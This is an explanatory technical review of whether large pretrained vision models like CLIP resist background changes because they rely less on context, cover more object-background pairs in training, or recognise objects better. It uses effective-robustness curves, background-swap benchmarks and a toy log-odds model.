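# Why larger pretrained vision models resist background changes: less use of context or broader training data

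## Two explanations for robustness to new backgrounds

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a list, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers build one by tuning a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs. This process allows the network to use the background as well as the object. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so grass helps predict the label "cow", and a network that responds to grass will score well on ordinary cow photographs.

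Image classifiers can fail when an object's surroundings differ between training and test data, a change called background shift. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, on three photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore"; for another, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs prove little, but the main experiment, which used wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest, showed the same problem. A classifier trained on images from ten sites mislabelled 19% of new animal images from those sites and 41% from nine other sites.

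Grass is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position instead of shape, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to both the shortcut cues present in a dataset and the way a network combines cues into a decision. The dispute over newer vision models is largely about which of these two factors changed.

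### CLIP and the meanings of "scale"

The best-known of the newer models is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million captioned images from the internet, adjusting them so that each image's embedding is closer to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" or "a photo of a camel", and CLIP picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

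Earlier classifiers mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP models lose less accuracy than these classifiers on many tests with unfamiliar styles, viewpoints or surroundings. For backgrounds, the advantage depends on the test. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They found that CLIP models did better than their overall accuracy would predict on six of ten visual factors, but background was not one of the six.

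People often credit the gains to "scale", which can mean more parameters, more training images, or more varied training images. CLIP differs from a typical ImageNet classifier in all three, and it also learns from captions, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

Comparisons within the CLIP family are more informative. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set that sorts photographs of 45 kinds of animal into an easy group with a common background and a hard group with a less common one. One CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass. The paper also examined network size and amount of training data separately. Moving from a small network (ViT-B/16) to a very large one (ViT-bigG/14) cut the average drop in accuracy between the groups from 20.0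 to 10.6 percentage points when both were trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned web images. Training the small network on two billion LAION images instead of 400 million cut the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images followed one trend, while models trained on OpenAI's own collection followed another and were more robust to background changes. So the source of the images affects robustness in a way that their number does not. But sources differ in more than variety, and neither comparison isolates the effect of variety.

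### Less context, broader data, or better recognition of the object

One explanation for the robustness is that larger pretrained models have a lower context weight. Context weight is how much a model's prediction changes when the background changes but the object stays the same. If this explanation is right, replacing the pasture behind a cow with a beach would change a CLIP model's output less than an older classifier's.

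A model that gives context less weight can still use it. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests an image encoder trained with CLIP's kind of objective, using a simple classifier on top of the encoder to recognise objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier scored 89.4% when the background came from another image of the same class and 77.3% when it came from a random class. Giving context less weight also does not always improve recognition. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, describe a dog that a viewer can identify only by the owners standing next to it. They contrast this with a cheetah photographed after snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

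The competing explanation is that larger models resist background changes because their training data is broader. CLIP's 400 million web training images include many cows on beaches, in streets and on trucks, so a photograph that counts as a background shift for an ImageNet classifier may be routine for CLIP. Under this explanation, CLIP need not treat backgrounds any differently from earlier models.

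A larger model may also be better at recognising cows, a possibility that is often overlooked. Object evidence is how strongly the object's own pixels support the correct label in a model. If it rises far enough, a misleading background no longer changes the answer, even though the background supports the wrong label as strongly as before.

### Three senses of coverage

"The training data already covers it" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

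The narrowest version of the training-data explanation is that the training set contains near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by finding the closest training image to each test image, measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a benchmark of sketched ImageNet classes, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and as high as 69% on those with a duplicate there.

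Mayilvahanan and colleagues then deleted from LAION every image that was more similar to a test image than ImageNet's nearest image was, and trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so near-copies cannot be the main reason for CLIP's performance. The experiment is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because the similarity score compares whole images, including their style. Removing the near-copies of one test photograph of a cow on a beach leaves most other images of cows on beaches in the training data.

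The next sense is pair coverage, which is how often the training data contains an object together with a given background or accompanying object. An image of a different cow, of another breed and on another beach, still counts towards coverage of cows on beaches. Pair coverage can be high for cows on beaches and close to zero for cows in swimming pools.

In the loosest sense, broader training data means more variety in general. The training set might contain no cows on beaches but show cows in forty other settings and beaches with dogs, horses and tractors. No single background would then reliably indicate any one class. If this variety explains the robustness, the benefit should extend to pairs of object and background that never occur in the training data. An experiment could test such pairs to distinguish general variety from pair coverage.

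### A toy model of accuracy

Accuracy alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations, as a simple calculation shows. Let *a* be the object evidence and *b* the context weight. The model's total score for the right answer is a + b on a typical background and a − b on an unusual one. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a score into an accuracy between 0 and 1, with a score of zero giving 50%.

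| Case | a | b | Typical background, σ(a+b) | Unusual background, σ(a−b) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 |
| Lower context weight | 1 | 0.2 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 7.9 |
| Stronger object evidence | 2.5 | 0.5 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded accuracies.) Cutting the context weight by more than half shrinks the gap from 19.5 points to 7.9. Raising the object evidence without changing the context weight shrinks it slightly further. This happens because σ flattens near 100%, so backgrounds have little visible effect on accuracy there. The last column alone therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though only one of them gives context less weight.

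The two cases do differ in the accuracy on typical backgrounds. A model that gives up a useful cue and gains nothing else gets worse on ordinary photographs, here by about five points, while a model with better object evidence improves everywhere. Converting accuracies to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy p, also separates them. On that scale the gap between typical and unusual backgrounds is exactly 2b, whatever the value of a. (A related correction, effective robustness, measures accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on standard data predicts.)

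On CounterAnimal, the small LAION-2B model scored 73.2% on the easy group and 53.2% on the hard group, which converts to a = 0.57 and b = 0.44. The very large one scored 87.6% and 77.0%, so a = 1.58 and b = 0.37. The gap in points roughly halved, but the implied context weight fell by only about 15%. If the context weight had stayed the same, the growth in object evidence alone would have cut the gap to about 12.5 points. When the same small network was trained on DFN-2B, a heavily filtered web collection, it scored 85.0% and 70.6%, so b was 0.43, almost the same as with LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues interpret the smaller drops as a sign that larger networks and cleaner data reduce reliance on background cues, but in the toy model, most of the change comes from better recognition of the animal.

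This reading is rough because CounterAnimal involves a choice among 1,000 classes instead of two, its easy and hard groups contain different animals as well as different backgrounds, and Wang and colleagues chose the groups based on one CLIP model's failures. The wildlife camera results are another reason for caution. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal and trained a new classifier on the crops, the gap between familiar and new sites fell from 22 points to 11, but in log-odds it barely changed, from 1.08 to 1.01. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so much of the remaining gap was probably due to lighting and camera angle, which also differ from site to site. A test of "new environments" will include their effects along with those of the background.

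Adding the two influences together is reasonable for one well-studied dataset, Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network's raw class scores for a composite were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, also describe recognition as a competition between the two kinds of evidence. When they painted the object out of the image, accuracy at naming it from the background was 13.3% across six representative models, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

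### How coverage can lower context weight

So far the two explanations look like rivals. They need not be, because the training data determines how much weight a background deserves.

Take a two-way choice between cows and camels, equally common in the data. Suppose pasture is the setting for 95% of the cow photographs and 5% of the camel photographs, and a beach is the setting for the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows a cow are the odds from the animal's appearance multiplied by the odds from the background, provided that the two are independent once the class is known. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, prove the general version of this, with a correction for classes that are not equally common. The sum has the same form as the toy model, and it supplies the ideal value of b:

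- at 95%, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so a beach counts against "cow" by odds of 19 to 1;
- at 70%, ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, or odds of about 7 to 3;
- at 50%, ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, and the background deserves no weight.

An ideal learner would thus give less weight to context when the training data shows cows in a wider range of settings. In that case, broader coverage makes the model robust by lowering the weight it gives to context, so neither can be singled out as the explanation.

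Eastwood and colleagues also show what happens when a cue's weight suits the training data but not the test data. In one of their synthetic datasets, a dependable cue agrees with the label 75% of the time, while an undependable one agrees 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in the other. When the two training sets are pooled in equal parts, the undependable cue is right 82.5% of the time and gets a weight of 1.55, against 1.10 for the dependable cue, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. At test time, the undependable cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and an ordinary classifier's accuracy was 9.9%.

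Real networks change in the predicted direction, though not by the ideal amount. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and background where a model does worst, was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. On the same birds against plain grey, all three networks scored between 93.7% and 94.7%. The evidence from the birds themselves had therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the drop in worst-group accuracy came from the weight on the background. Treating the grey-background score as σ(a) and worst-group accuracy as σ(a−b) puts b at about 0.45, 1.7 and 3.2. At 95%, b was below the ideal 2.94, possibly because the network had already learned from ImageNet and recognised the birds well from the start.

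The ideal weight depends on the proportion of cows that stand in pastures, not the number of photographs, so the larger datasets used in web-scale training do not by themselves change it. If 95% of the cows are in pastures, a set of 1,000 cow photographs has 50 cows elsewhere, and a set of a million has 50,000. The larger set has a thousand times the pair coverage, but the ideal weight is 2.94 for both. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that enlarging a dataset by orders of magnitude does not remove its shortcut opportunities, and Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified case that a model trained with CLIP's objective learns backgrounds that correlate strongly with captions.

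Broader training data could also explain the robustness without any change in context weight. With 50,000 examples away from pasture, a large network can learn what cows on beaches look like as a special case. In the toy model, this would add a bonus *c* to the score only for pairs of object and background that are common in the training data. A cow on a beach then scores a − b + c and is classified correctly. A cow in a swimming pool gets no bonus, so its score remains a − b. The network would be robust on every benchmark whose pairs occur often on the web, but not on rarer pairs.

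Broader coverage could also help by improving the object evidence, since photographs of cows in many places show them from more angles and in more kinds of light. This would also leave b unchanged, but it would help on every background, including the swimming pool.

### Predictions for each kind of evidence

The table shows how the explanations differ on five kinds of evidence. Attribution, in the third row, means estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. If broad coverage lowered the context weight, the first column applies in every row, and retraining on narrower data should also raise the weight again for all backgrounds at once.

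| Evidence | Lower context weight | Stronger object evidence | Pair coverage, context weight unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy curves across models | The gap shrinks in log-odds as well as in points | Accuracy rises on all backgrounds; the gap shrinks in points but not in log-odds | The gap shrinks only on tests whose pairs are common in the training data |
| Altered images | Swapping the background moves the scores less, for familiar and rare pairs alike | Scores move as much as before, but the top answer changes less often | Common pairs hold up; rare pairs fail as before |
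| Attribution | The background's contribution falls in absolute terms | The background's share falls, but only because the object's contribution grows | The background still contributes heavily, for or against the label depending on the pair |
| Retraining and co-occurrence counts | Pair counts predict little once context weight is known | More images of the object help, whatever the setting | Removing a pair from the data hurts that pair and few others |
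| Theory and planted biases | The learned weight follows the strength of the planted correlation | Accuracy on the object alone rises while the planted cue keeps its weight | Robustness stops at the combinations present in training |

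## Accuracy curves across many models

Better object recognition can by itself shrink the accuracy gap between ordinary and unusual photographs. A fair comparison of robustness therefore needs models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, and these are hard to find. Researchers instead test many models and work out how well a model with a given accuracy on ordinary photographs usually does on unusual ones.

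### Measuring effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed effective robustness for this purpose in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, where the photographs differ in some way from the training data. Model B scores 90% and 76%, so it loses 14 points where A loses five. Ranking the models by shifted accuracy alone would put B first, mostly because B is better on the standard test.

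The measurement has four steps:

1. Test many ordinary models on both sets and plot each one as a point, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis.
2. Convert both accuracies to log-odds. On that scale the points usually fall close to a straight line.
3. Fit the line using only models that learned from the usual training set and had no special treatment for robustness.
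4. For a new model, find the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from its standard accuracy, and subtract this from its actual shifted accuracy.

If acc₁ is a model's standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy, the prediction and the effective robustness ρ are

β(x) = σ(w · ln(x/(1−x)) + k)

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where w and k are the slope and intercept of the line, and σ converts log-odds back into an accuracy. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

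EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, the most accurate model Taori and colleagues tested, scored 88.3% on ImageNet, or 2.02 in log-odds. The shifted set was ImageNetV2, new photographs that some of the same researchers had gathered earlier by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's test set. The line predicted a drop of 8.6 points, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so ρ was about +1.1 points.

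In the toy model, the log-odds are a + b on typical backgrounds and a − b on unusual ones. Models with the same context weight b but different object evidence a lie on a line of slope 1 that is 2b below the diagonal. Better object recognition moves a model along this line and leaves ρ at zero, while a lower context weight moves the model above it. Effective robustness would directly test context weight if every model had learned from the same data and the shifted set changed only the background.

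A model can have a positive ρ without performing better on the shifted set, because getting worse at the standard test can also move it above the line. Some of the models Taori and colleagues tested were trained on images with tiny pixel changes designed to mislead them. On a test of whether predictions hold despite small changes between video frames, these models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable ordinary models.

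### Larger training sets before CLIP

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of the models, 78 were ordinary classifiers, 86 used a technique intended to make them robust, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet's standard training set. The robustness techniques rarely helped on natural photographs. Robustness to artificial noise and blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

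More training data was the main exception, though its benefits were small and irregular:

| Model | Training data beyond standard ImageNet | ρ on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | A larger version of ImageNet with 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (one of several) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent | JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images | +1.1 |
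| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 |

The ResNet-101 gained nothing from JFT-300M, which Taori and colleagues count as 300 times the usual amount of data. NoisyStudent used the same collection and did gain, but it also had a different network and training method. The largest gain in the table came from a much smaller collection, so the number of images is a poor predictor of the gain.

Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, using between a half and a thirty-second of its images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line. The toy model would predict this for backgrounds, because discarding photographs at random weakens the object evidence but leaves the ideal context weight unchanged. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise rules out training set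 size as a cause of CLIP's high effective robustness when the mix of images stays fixed.

Larger gains appeared on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where ρ reached 29.1 points for models with extra training data. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra data might also contain renditions. They asked the researchers who had worked with the Instagram images for more information, which was needed to tell whether the models had generalised to a new style or had already learned it. The same uncertainty applies to images with unusual backgrounds, such as cows on beaches, because the extra data might contain those too.

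### CLIP's results and ObjectNet

CLIP's gains were much larger. OpenAI reported in its 2021 announcement of CLIP that the model matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples, and closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap" between ImageNet and harder tests.

OpenAI suggested that ordinary classifiers learn whatever raises their benchmark score, even if it doesn't help on other data. To test this, it fitted a simple classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's image embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve. On a plot of accuracy on other datasets against ImageNet accuracy, the model moved right but not up, so its effective robustness fell.

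The result shows that part of ImageNet accuracy comes from knowledge that is useful only on ImageNet. That knowledge may include typical backgrounds, the way ImageNet divides similar objects into classes, or the kinds of photographs people upload to the sites it drew on. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), one of the harder tests, was made with backgrounds in mind. Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned workers one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera viewpoints. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of them also in ImageNet. Six leading ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 had a drop in performance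 of 40–45% on the shared classes.

Because ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, the drop is hard to attribute. A chair might lie on its side in a washroom, photographed from above. If CLIP recognises it and an older classifier does not, CLIP may be less dependent on the room, or it may simply know what chairs look like from above. The backgrounds are also fairly mild. All of them are rooms in a home, many have little clutter, and the object is usually in the centre of the picture. Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, rotation and viewpoint for every photograph, so separate curves for each are possible, but the usual plot combines them all into one accuracy. (CounterAnimal, by contrast, sorts its photographs by background.)

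### Which dataset counts as standard

The accuracy a model must exceed to count as robust depends on the test set used for the horizontal axis. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing this test set can reverse the ranking. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models were generally more robust when the horizontal axis was accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models were mostly more robust when it was accuracy on YFCC photographs held back from training.

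Both groups benefited from a standard test that did not match their training. A model tends to score lower on such a test, which lowers the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for it. The model then beats the prediction without being any better on the shifted photographs.

ImageNet models can gain from the same effect. Shi and colleagues compared them with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The ImageNet models' effective robustness averaged 2.58 points across three shifted sets when CIFAR-10 was the only standard test, but 0.04 when ImageNet accuracy was included as well.

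To include a second standard test, Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, the prediction becomes

β(x, y) = σ(w₁ · ln(x/(1−x)) + w₂ · ln(y/(1−y)) + k)

They fitted the plane to models trained on YFCC alone, on LAION alone, and on mixtures of the two. They made the test sets by matching captions to ImageNet class names, because neither dataset has class labels. The shifted sets were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

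| Models | Shifted test | ρ with ImageNet as the only standard | ρ with two standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP models trained by Shi and colleagues on 15 million YFCC images | Average of four | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| | ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 |
| CLIP models trained by Shi and colleagues on 15 million LAION images | Average of four | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| | ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | Average of four | 22.59 | 1.30 |
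| | ImageNet-R | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| | ObjectNet | 6.94 | −1.35 |

The downloaded models are the strongest check, because Shi and colleagues did not use them to fit the plane. Measured against the plane, nearly all of the models' advantage disappeared, except for 7.49 points on ImageNet-R. Measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, their advantage was 39.80 points on ImageNet-R and 38.92 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 6.94 on ObjectNet, the one test that deliberately varies backgrounds. Most of CLIP's unusual robustness on these plots therefore concerns drawings and other renditions.

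Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models classifying images by class name alone have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) keeps ImageNet as its only baseline because most CLIP models are clearly more robust than ordinary classifiers to shifts away from ImageNet. These positions are compatible because only Shi and colleagues account for what the models learned from the web. *Interpreting CLIP* also reports no effective robustness for CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with captions, so learning from captions is not enough by itself.

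The two-test method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it does not directly apply to OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose data is private. Shi and colleagues also point out that a "shifted" test set may not be much of a shift for a model trained on a large part of the web. Neither version of the plot can confirm this coverage explanation, because neither shows which photographs were in the training data.

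### One visual factor at a time

Tu and colleagues avoided some of ObjectNet's mixing of factors by using ImageNet-X, which labels the photographs in ImageNet's validation set by factors such as pose, background and lighting. For each of the ten factors with enough photographs, they plotted each model's accuracy on the photographs with that label against its accuracy on all of ImageNet-X, and fitted a line on a scale similar to log-odds. Besides the CLIP and ImageNet models already mentioned, they tested 44 CLIP models that had been trained further on ImageNet.

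CLIP models did better than expected when the object was unusually small or large, when its colour, shape or texture was unusual, and on a factor called "subcategory". They did worse than other models on pose and on partly visible objects. For background, CLIP models and ImageNet models followed a similar trend, so the comparison gives no evidence that CLIP has a lower context weight.

This result is hard to reconcile with CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet when measured against the ImageNet-only baseline. ObjectNet varies background and pose, but CLIP has no advantage on either factor in ImageNet-X. One possible reason is that every photograph in ImageNet-X comes from ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet has learned from other photographs from the same source, including some with less typical backgrounds, but probably from few scenes like a chair lying on its side in a washroom. ImageNet-X may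 therefore understate how much a change of background reduces an ImageNet model's accuracy on images from other sources.

CLIP models trained on OpenAI's collection did better than those trained on LAION on pose as well as background, but the LAION models did better on shape. A difference in the kinds of scenes and poses in each collection would fit this pattern better than OpenAI's collection simply being cleaner, which should have helped on shape too. However, Tu and colleagues did not count the scenes and poses in each collection. They tried five other ways of wording the class descriptions given to CLIP, which changed overall accuracy but left the models on the same trend lines, so the wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

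Tu and colleagues also found that accuracy on the background photographs stayed close to overall accuracy for all kinds of model, unlike accuracy on small or oddly shaped objects. They suggest that this is "likely" because background variation is abundant in pretraining data, which "encourages models to downweight context and develop object-centric representations". This would combine the two explanations, with broader training data leading models to use context less.

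Tu and colleagues did not test the conjecture. They only compared models that were already trained, whereas a test would have to vary the backgrounds in the training data and measure how much the models depend on them. Their results also raise a difficulty for the conjecture, because the ImageNet models were just as stable as CLIP on background despite learning from far fewer images. Either ImageNet already has enough variety to produce the effect, in which case web-scale data adds little, or the photographs that ImageNet-X labels for background are not very misleading.

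Tu and colleagues also propose a way to estimate coverage before training a model, but they give no results for it. The method would use an existing network to convert the labelled ImageNet-X photographs into embeddings, then average the embeddings for each factor. Each image in a candidate training set would count towards the factor with the nearest average. This would not measure pair coverage. A cow on a beach and a dog in a kitchen could both count as "background", so a dataset could have a high background total without containing any cows on beaches.

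The study includes several encoders newer than the original CLIP, such as SigLIP, which learns from captions with a different training objective, and models trained on filtered web data. Filtering improved average accuracy over ImageNet and six shifted sets. With the same network (ViT-L/14) and 400 million images each, the average was 76% for the filtered MetaCLIP collection and 68% for LAION. But this average mixes standard and shifted accuracy, so it doesn't measure effective robustness, and Tu and colleagues' separate scores for filtered data cover large objects, shape and colour, but not background.

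SigLIP's clearest background result comes from ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures with one part devoted to backgrounds. Each model chose between the right class and three wrong ones, which were one model's most confident mistakes. When a CLIP model supplied the mistakes, it scored 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, while SigLIP scored 69%. When SigLIP supplied them, it still scored 65%, and CLIP scored 23%. SigLIP's lead was about as large on the parts of ImageNet-D that vary texture and material, which points more to better recognition in general than to a special resistance to background changes.

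### Three models at the same point

Even a clean curve would not show whether larger models resist background changes because they use context less or because their training data is broader. Suppose ordinary classifiers have a context weight of 0.5. Their line predicts that log-odds fall by 1 between ImageNet photographs of cows in pastures and photographs of cows on beaches from another source. A new model scores 76.9% on the pasture photographs and 69.0% on the beach photographs. The line predicted 55.0% for the beach photographs, so the model's effective robustness is 14 points. At least three different models would produce these same numbers.

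| Model | Log-odds on ImageNet pastures | Log-odds on beaches | Fall when a pasture becomes a beach | Fall when a pasture becomes a swimming pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower context weight (a = 1, b = 0.2) | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wider pair coverage (a = 0.7, b = 0.5, and a bonus of 0.6 for cows on beaches) | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Stronger object evidence (a = 1.3, b = 0.5, and a penalty of 0.6 on ImageNet) | 1.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

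The penalty in the last row represents everything a model misses by not training on ImageNet, such as its class boundaries and style of photograph. Removing it would raise the model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.9% to 85.8%. CLIP gained about as much when OpenAI adapted it to ImageNet, which suggests that the size of the penalty is realistic. Removing the penalty would leave the model's accuracy on the beaches unchanged, and its effective robustness would fall to zero because its context weight is the same as an ordinary classifier's.

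Adding a second standard test does not identify the right row either. If half the cows in a web test set were in pastures and half on beaches, an ordinary classifier with 76.9% on the pastures would score 65.9% overall. The model with lower context weight and the one with wider coverage would both score 72.9%, and the one with stronger object evidence would score 77.4%. All three beat the ordinary classifier on the web photographs as well as on the beaches, so a prediction that includes web accuracy could account for much of the advantage in every case. When CLIP's effective robustness disappears in Shi and colleagues' analysis, the cause could be any of the three.

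The last two columns of the table show how background changes would distinguish the three models. Moving the same cow from a pasture to a beach shifts the log-odds by 1.0 for the model with stronger object evidence, but by only 0.4 for the models with lower context weight and wider coverage. Putting the cow in a swimming pool, a rare combination in the training data, distinguishes those two.

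## Tests that change or remove the background

The most direct way to measure how much weight a model gives to context is to keep the object and change only its background. Researchers paste cut-out objects onto new backgrounds, paint the background grey, or use an image generator to put objects in unlikely places. Their papers report the effects in percentage points, and the log-odds figures below were calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

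### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made a widely used test called ImageNet-9. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. A program cuts out each object and pastes it onto a background from another photograph. The test has three main versions:

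- In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class, so a bird gets a different bird's background.
- In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class.
- In Mixed-Next, it always comes from the next class on the list, so the background consistently supports the same wrong answer.

The main measure is the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, which Xiao and colleagues call the BG-gap. In both sets, the pasted objects have rough edges and sometimes carry traces of their old background, so comparing the two largely cancels the effect of these flaws. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would mix that effect with the effect of changing the background.

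A network that ignores backgrounds should have a gap near zero. Xiao and colleagues found this in a network they trained on Mixed-Rand images, where the background gives no information about the class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that contained the right object. On backgrounds alone, it scored about 15%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing.

Ordinary networks did have a gap, and its size depended on the training data. Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs of the nine classes and five trained on all of ImageNet.

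| Training data | Network | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes only | Least accurate of the five | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| | ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 1.06 |
| | Most accurate of the five | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 1.05 |
| All of ImageNet | Least accurate of the five | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 0.59 |
| | ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 0.37 |
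| | Most accurate of the five | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 0.52 |

Among the networks trained on nine classes, the gap shrinks from 22 to 13 points as accuracy improves, but in log-odds it stays between 1.00 and 1.06 for all five. The more accurate networks recognised the objects better and gave the background about as much weight as the others did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models depend on backgrounds less, but they also found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy are better at naming the class from the background alone. That finding is easier to explain if the more accurate models get stronger evidence from the object than if they give less weight to context.

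Training on all of ImageNet, by contrast, cut the gap in log-odds to roughly half, and for ResNet-50 to about a third. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues divided the nine classes into 144 narrower ones, but this reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Using 16 times as many photographs of the same classes raised accuracy but barely changed the gap in points. They left the question open, but suggested that the photographs of other classes might be responsible. This would be broad training data in the loosest sense. A network that has also learned about fences, tents and tractors has seen grass behind many things that are not animals. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, because a network with 1,000 possible answers can make mistakes unrelated to the background, which narrow the gap.

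*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) gives the idea some support. It compares three kinds of network, each pretrained on either the usual ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, or a larger version with about 21,000. With the larger version, the accuracy lost to a change of background fell from 27.8 to 23.2 points for ResNet-50, from 24.4 to 20.4 for a vision transformer (ViT), and from 35.1 to 26.8 for MLP-Mixer. The larger version also has more photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra classes. CLIP, with a simple classifier fitted on top, lost 25.4 points, more than three of these six networks, although it had learned from far more images than any of them.

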